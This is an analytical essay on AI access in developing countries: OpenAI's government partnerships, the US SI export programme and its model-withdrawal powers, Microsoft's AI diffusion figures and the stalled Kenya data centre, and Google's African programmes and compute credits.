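Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has defended working with undemocratic governments. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, he thinks engagement can push them towards openness. Critics answer that Americans made the same argument about trade with China twenty years ago, and that Beijing's policies hardened while American companies profited.

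A better defence is that OpenAI can set limits on what the government does with its models. Its rules forbid using them for mass surveillance or persecution in any country, including its partners. If the UAE had built its AI on downloaded Chinese models, no supplier could have limited how it used them. The strength of this defence depends on whether OpenAI can see what a government customer is doing, and whether it would give up a very large contract to enforce its rules. The second question became more pressing in November 2026, when OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi while funds from the region were reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

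The phrase makes more sense as a description of the supplier. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasts American AI with China's "autocratic version of AI", and by that standard a monarchy that buys American AI is on the democratic side. OpenAI sets a stricter standard in its principles for national security partnerships, where it argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "regimes unaccountable to their populations", should decide how governments use AI. The UAE would struggle to meet this stricter standard.

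### What Washington adds and can take away

The US government is effectively a party to these partnerships, though not formally. In 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote AI exports so that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as CyberScoop quotes the order. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

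Groups of companies apply with a full package of chips, data, models, security and applications. The US government received 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). It approved a first 33 in November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The chosen packages get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies can also apply for single deals without offering the full package, which may suit smaller countries better. OpenAI is an anchor partner, and the programme supports its agreement with Chile.

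The same government can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A legal analysis on Just Security calls the breadth of the order "unprecedented".

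A nineteen-day interruption is much harder on a hospital or tax office that has built a service on the withdrawn model than on someone who can switch to another. An order to withdraw a model can stop a service at once, whereas refusing a chip licence leaves existing machines running. A data centre inside the country offers little protection against such an order as long as an American company controls the model it runs.

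Some governments will respond by looking for models elsewhere. According to an article on Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so these figures don't show what ministries use. But no foreign government can recall a model that a country has already downloaded, and each withdrawal makes downloadable models more attractive.

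Supporters of the partnerships can reply that Washington's backing gets a small state things it could never obtain alone. Such a state has little influence with a chipmaker whose products are scarce, or with a bank that has never financed a data centre in the region. An American government that wants the deal to succeed can speed up export licences and help find the loan. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) opened the way for exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. American backing can also help with security, though in the Gulf it has made data centres a target.

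This argument is serious, and for chips it is close to decisive, since no other country can supply them in comparable quality and quantity. It is weaker on finance, because a referral does not itself provide a loan. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, also warn that the government may approve deals that companies would have made anyway, which would favour customers who can already pay. Qatar, which is small but very rich, got access to chips on an enormous scale, while Chile, with Washington's support in the same month, got a work plan that has yet to be written.

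## Adoption figures and credits: how Microsoft and Google describe access

OpenAI's partnerships vary too much to be combined into one measure of access. Microsoft uses a single figure it calls "AI diffusion", the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. By this measure, about one working-age person in five now uses AI. Google mostly describes its work in Africa as a set of programmes, from undersea cables to free student subscriptions. Both companies also give away compute credits.

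### How Microsoft counts users

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates the share of a population that uses AI. The company starts with Windows computers whose owners let them send it usage data, and calculates what share of these users visit AI sites, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of usage a month, who would lower the figure. It then multiplies the share by an estimate of how many people have a PC or tablet, and scales the result up to allow for phones.

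Suppose 20 per cent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, and the device estimate is 30 per cent. That gives 6 per cent of working-age people using AI on a computer. If phones account for twice as much of the country's web traffic as computers, the researchers assume the same holds for AI, which adds 12 per cent. They then subtract the people who probably do both:

6% + 12% − (6% × 12%) ≈ 17.3%.

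About two-thirds of this estimate depends on the assumption about phones. If people there used AI no more on phones than on computers, the estimate would be 11.6 per cent. Misra and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to validate, and it matters most in poor countries, where people mainly go online by phone.

The data is also thin in parts of Africa. Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda all fell below the researchers' thresholds for a separate estimate, so more than 300 million people share one regional figure. Microsoft's figures are probably more reliable for trends than for levels, since it makes the same assumptions each time.

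### The gap between North and South

Microsoft published its latest figures on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the regional numbers.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
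| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but relative to where each started, use grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. Over the whole period in the table, the ratio between North and South hardly changed.

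Microsoft's averages imply that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age population and had roughly two-thirds of the new users in early 2026. It would be fairer to say that adoption there is growing at nearly the same pace from a much lower base.

AI production is far more unequal than AI use. Microsoft estimated in its first *AI Diffusion Report* that the United States and China have 86 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Yet the United States, which builds both data centres and models, ranked only 21st for use in early 2026, at 31.3 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates came first at 70.1 per cent. Because Microsoft's table ranks countries by use, a country can be near the top without owning a data centre or a model.

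The measure also doesn't capture how much people do with AI. Someone who asks for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. OpenAI's report on the capability overhang tried to measure this, though only among paying subscribers. Because Microsoft looks for visits to known AI sites, a clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own server would probably not count, even though this kind of use depends least on a foreign supplier.

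Downloadable models matter particularly in Africa. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot and family of open models, is two to four times higher there than in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the chatbot being free and not requiring a credit card, and to promotion by Chinese firms such as Huawei through partnerships and telecom services. It also cites DeepSeek's release of its weights under a licence that lets developers adapt them. Microsoft concludes that open models could bring in the next billion users, but it worries about safety oversight and Chinese influence.

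### Brad Smith's argument

Microsoft president Brad Smith argues for spreading AI widely in his essay *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), addressed to the incoming Trump administration. He calls AI a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the whole economy, as electricity did. Such technologies bring benefits when many people know how to use them. For example, machine tools spread quickly in nineteenth-century America because the land-grant colleges trained more mechanical engineers.

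Microsoft applies the same reasoning to poorer countries in its diffusion reports, blaming low AI use on a lack of electricity, internet access and digital skills. Its figures partly support this. About 66 per cent of people in the South have internet access, compared with 90 per cent in the North. If the South caught up and its connected people kept using AI at their current rate, the share of its population using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, and the gap with the North would shrink by nearly half. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less schooled.

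Language also affects adoption. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In South Korea, use rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 per cent in early 2026, as OpenAI's models got much better at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. New government policies and a craze for AI-generated cartoons also contributed to the rise. Korean, however, has far more written text for models to learn from than most African languages do.

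The other half of Smith's essay is about China. He argues that the first country to spread its AI abroad will probably win, and points to Huawei, which sold subsidised telecom equipment across the developing world until many national networks depended on it. China was also starting to offer developing countries subsidised chips and data centres. Smith doesn't want the US government to match the subsidies. He thinks American companies and investors can outspend China if regulation doesn't slow them down, though he accepts that development banks and foreign aid may have a role in some places.

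DeepSeek's rise in Africa counts against the claim about the advantage of arriving first. It became popular more than two years after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that people switch chatbots easily when a free one appears. The claim is more convincing for data centres and cloud services, where switching is expensive. Smith expects a country that standardises on a Chinese platform to keep relying on it. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's platform, which is a good reason for governments to be careful about either.

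The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) partly agrees with Smith. The Bank thinks developing countries can benefit from AI without building enormous models, and it recommends cheap tools that work by text message or voice call. But it doesn't think importing AI tools is enough. It wants countries to adapt AI to their own languages and institutions, and to make sure national systems work with several suppliers.

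### The chip rule and the $50 billion

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, in which "diffusion" meant the spread of chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom faced few limits on buying advanced chips, and rivals such as China and Russia could buy none, according to GZERO Media. Middle-tier countries, including India, Switzerland and Israel, could buy only limited numbers.

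In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, Smith called for dropping the caps but keeping the security standards for data centres and the checks against smuggling to China. He argued that customers in the middle tier could no longer be sure of buying the capacity they would need, and would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

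Smith had a fair point about planning, since it is hard to build a national service on a supply that might run out. But the countries he named, such as Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, are mostly rich or middle-income. A poor country that wanted a few hundred chips would probably not have come near a national cap, so removing the cap did little for it.

Microsoft's main offer to poorer countries came a year later, at the New Delhi summit. Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) that the company was on pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. The money is for infrastructure, skills, AI in more languages, local innovation and tracking progress, according to *Microsoft to invest USD 50 billion in Global South AI expansion* (2026). Microsoft reports training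 5.6 million people in India in 2025 and aims to reach 20 million there by 2030.

Deccan Herald (2026) reported that the total includes $17.5 billion Microsoft had already announced for India, which leaves $32.5 billion for the rest of the South. The phrase "on pace" also suggests that Microsoft had planned much of the spending anyway. For comparison, it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year alone, more than half of it in the United States. Microsoft also owns the data centres it builds and expects customers to pay to use them, so most of this kind of investment is not a gift.

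### The data centre in Kenya

Kenya shows what can happen when too few customers are ready to pay. During President William Ruto's state visit to Washington in May 2024, Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company that later led Stargate UAE, promised a $1 billion data centre about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi. It would run on geothermal power and provide cloud services to government and business. Two years later, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that the project was unlikely to go ahead. The partners had aimed to open the centre in May 2026, but Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls Due To Lack of Power Capacity* reported that Microsoft's website still listed no cloud region in East Africa.

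Ruto blamed the electricity supply. He said that the data centre needed 1,000 megawatts, that the country had 3,000, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country", although his figures imply a third.

The figure also looks too high for a $1 billion project. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion for 1,000 megawatts, so $1 billion would pay for about 33 megawatts at that rate. Even if Kenya's data centre cost only a third as much per megawatt, it would need 100 megawatts, about 3 per cent of the national supply. Ruto was probably describing the site at its full size. A lack of power could rule out the full site, but it doesn't explain why a $1 billion first phase stalled.

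Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) offers a better explanation, citing people familiar with the talks. Microsoft and G42 asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity each year. The talks broke down because the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. The companies may still build something smaller. PC Gamer reports that John Tanui, a senior official at Kenya's information ministry, told an interviewer that the plans were "not failed or withdrawn".

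Microsoft's request was normal business practice, because a half-empty data centre loses money. But it would have moved the risk from one of the world's richest companies to a government with many other demands on its budget. Nvidia, by contrast, takes on this kind of risk for some regional cloud companies by promising to pay for capacity that nobody else rents.

The case also weakens Smith's argument that private capital can provide most of the funding. Kenya has geothermal power and one of Africa's stronger technology industries, and it had White House support at the time, but the investment still depended on public money. A development bank could have guaranteed part of the payments, the kind of role Smith mentioned only in passing. Alternatively, the partners could have started with a small site and expanded it as customers came.

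### Google's programmes in Africa

Google's most lasting contribution to access in Africa is probably its undersea cables, along with the hubs that connect them to networks on land. One cable, Equiano, runs from Portugal down the west coast to South Africa. A cable lasts for decades and carries traffic to any company's services, including DeepSeek's. Google benefits too, since people who come online tend to use its search engine and YouTube. But the cable doesn't help a town that has no connection to the coast, and it doesn't give anyone the means to train a model.

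The free student subscriptions have the smallest lasting benefit. They last one year, and as with Malta's free ChatGPT Plus, users who don't pay afterwards keep only the skills they learned. A year is long enough for students to find out whether the tools are worth the money, and the offer is a cheap way for Google to win customers just before they start earning.

Google has put $17 million into African universities over four years, an average of $4.25 million a year, and is adding another $9 million. The lasting benefit will depend on how much of the money the universities spend on doctorates and new courses, which outlast the grant, unlike licences.

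Google's open speech data for African languages comes closest to technology transfer. Many people in Africa speak languages with little written text, and some of them can't read, so a farm-advice service may need to understand speech. Recordings with accurate transcripts are slow and expensive to collect. Once they are public, a university in Kampala can use them to train a model that runs on its own machines, even if Google later loses interest. Google's competitors can use the data too. Google will probably get the most out of it because it has the most compute, but the data still removes an obstacle that money for chips can't.

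Google's applied AI lab in Ghana started only in 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect. A company lab can train local researchers who later teach or start firms, but it can also hire the best people away from universities that can't match its salaries. The lab's effect will depend heavily on whether staff are allowed to publish their work and whether they build things for local users.

### What credits buy

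A grant of $9 million sounds like a lot of computing. If universities spent all of it on chips at $3 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, they would get

$9 million ÷ $3 = 3 million chip-hours,

or about 340 chips running for a year. This is an upper limit, because it leaves nothing for salaries, storage or data. Rental prices also rose by about 20 per cent in early 2026, according to Nvidia, and at $3.60 an hour the same money would rent only 285 chips.

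Three million chip-hours would be enough to train about six small models from scratch, by the earlier estimate of 500,000 hours each, or to do around 9,000 runs that adapt an existing model to a local language. That is generous for adapting models but very little for building them. If a hundred universities shared the chips equally, each would have three or four chips.

The terms of credits matter as much as the amount. Credits expire, and they usually work only for certain services, which may not include the newest chips or other companies' models. The holder also can't exchange them for cash to pay an engineer.

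Suppose a start-up receives $25,000 in credits that expire after two years. If it runs one chip for eight hours a day at $3 an hour, it will use about $17,500 and lose the rest. If it trains a model on eight chips around the clock at the same rate, the credits will run out in 43 days. Neither pattern is unusual, so either the expiry date or the total can limit how much a start-up benefits.

Switching to another cloud company also costs money. Cloud companies often charge for moving data out, but at an assumed 10 cents a gigabyte, moving 20 terabytes of recordings would cost only $2,000. Rebuilding software usually costs more. A start-up that has used one company's database, log-in system and model service may need months of engineers' time to rebuild them elsewhere. Choosing open models and standard tools from the start can avoid much of this work, but the cloud company's own tools are often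 quicker to set up, which is tempting when the credits are about to expire.

Direct evidence on how often lock-in traps African start-ups is scarce. Credits avoid the payment and exchange-rate problems of renting compute from abroad, because the user doesn't need a foreign bank card or dollars. But those problems return when the credits run out and the start-up, which now has paying customers, must pay a dollar bill from income in naira or shillings. Lock-in is therefore likely to be harder on a start-up in Lagos than on one in London, even if their contracts are identical.

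Defenders of credits can reply that credits are free to the user and start work that would otherwise not happen. A research group with no computers loses little by accepting them, and a successful trial may persuade a ministry or donor to pay for the next stage. This is a good argument for work with a clear end, such as transcribing an archive or adapting an open model, as long as the group downloads the results in time. It is weaker for a service that people will rely on every day. Before accepting credits for such a service, the group should know who will pay the bill in the third year.
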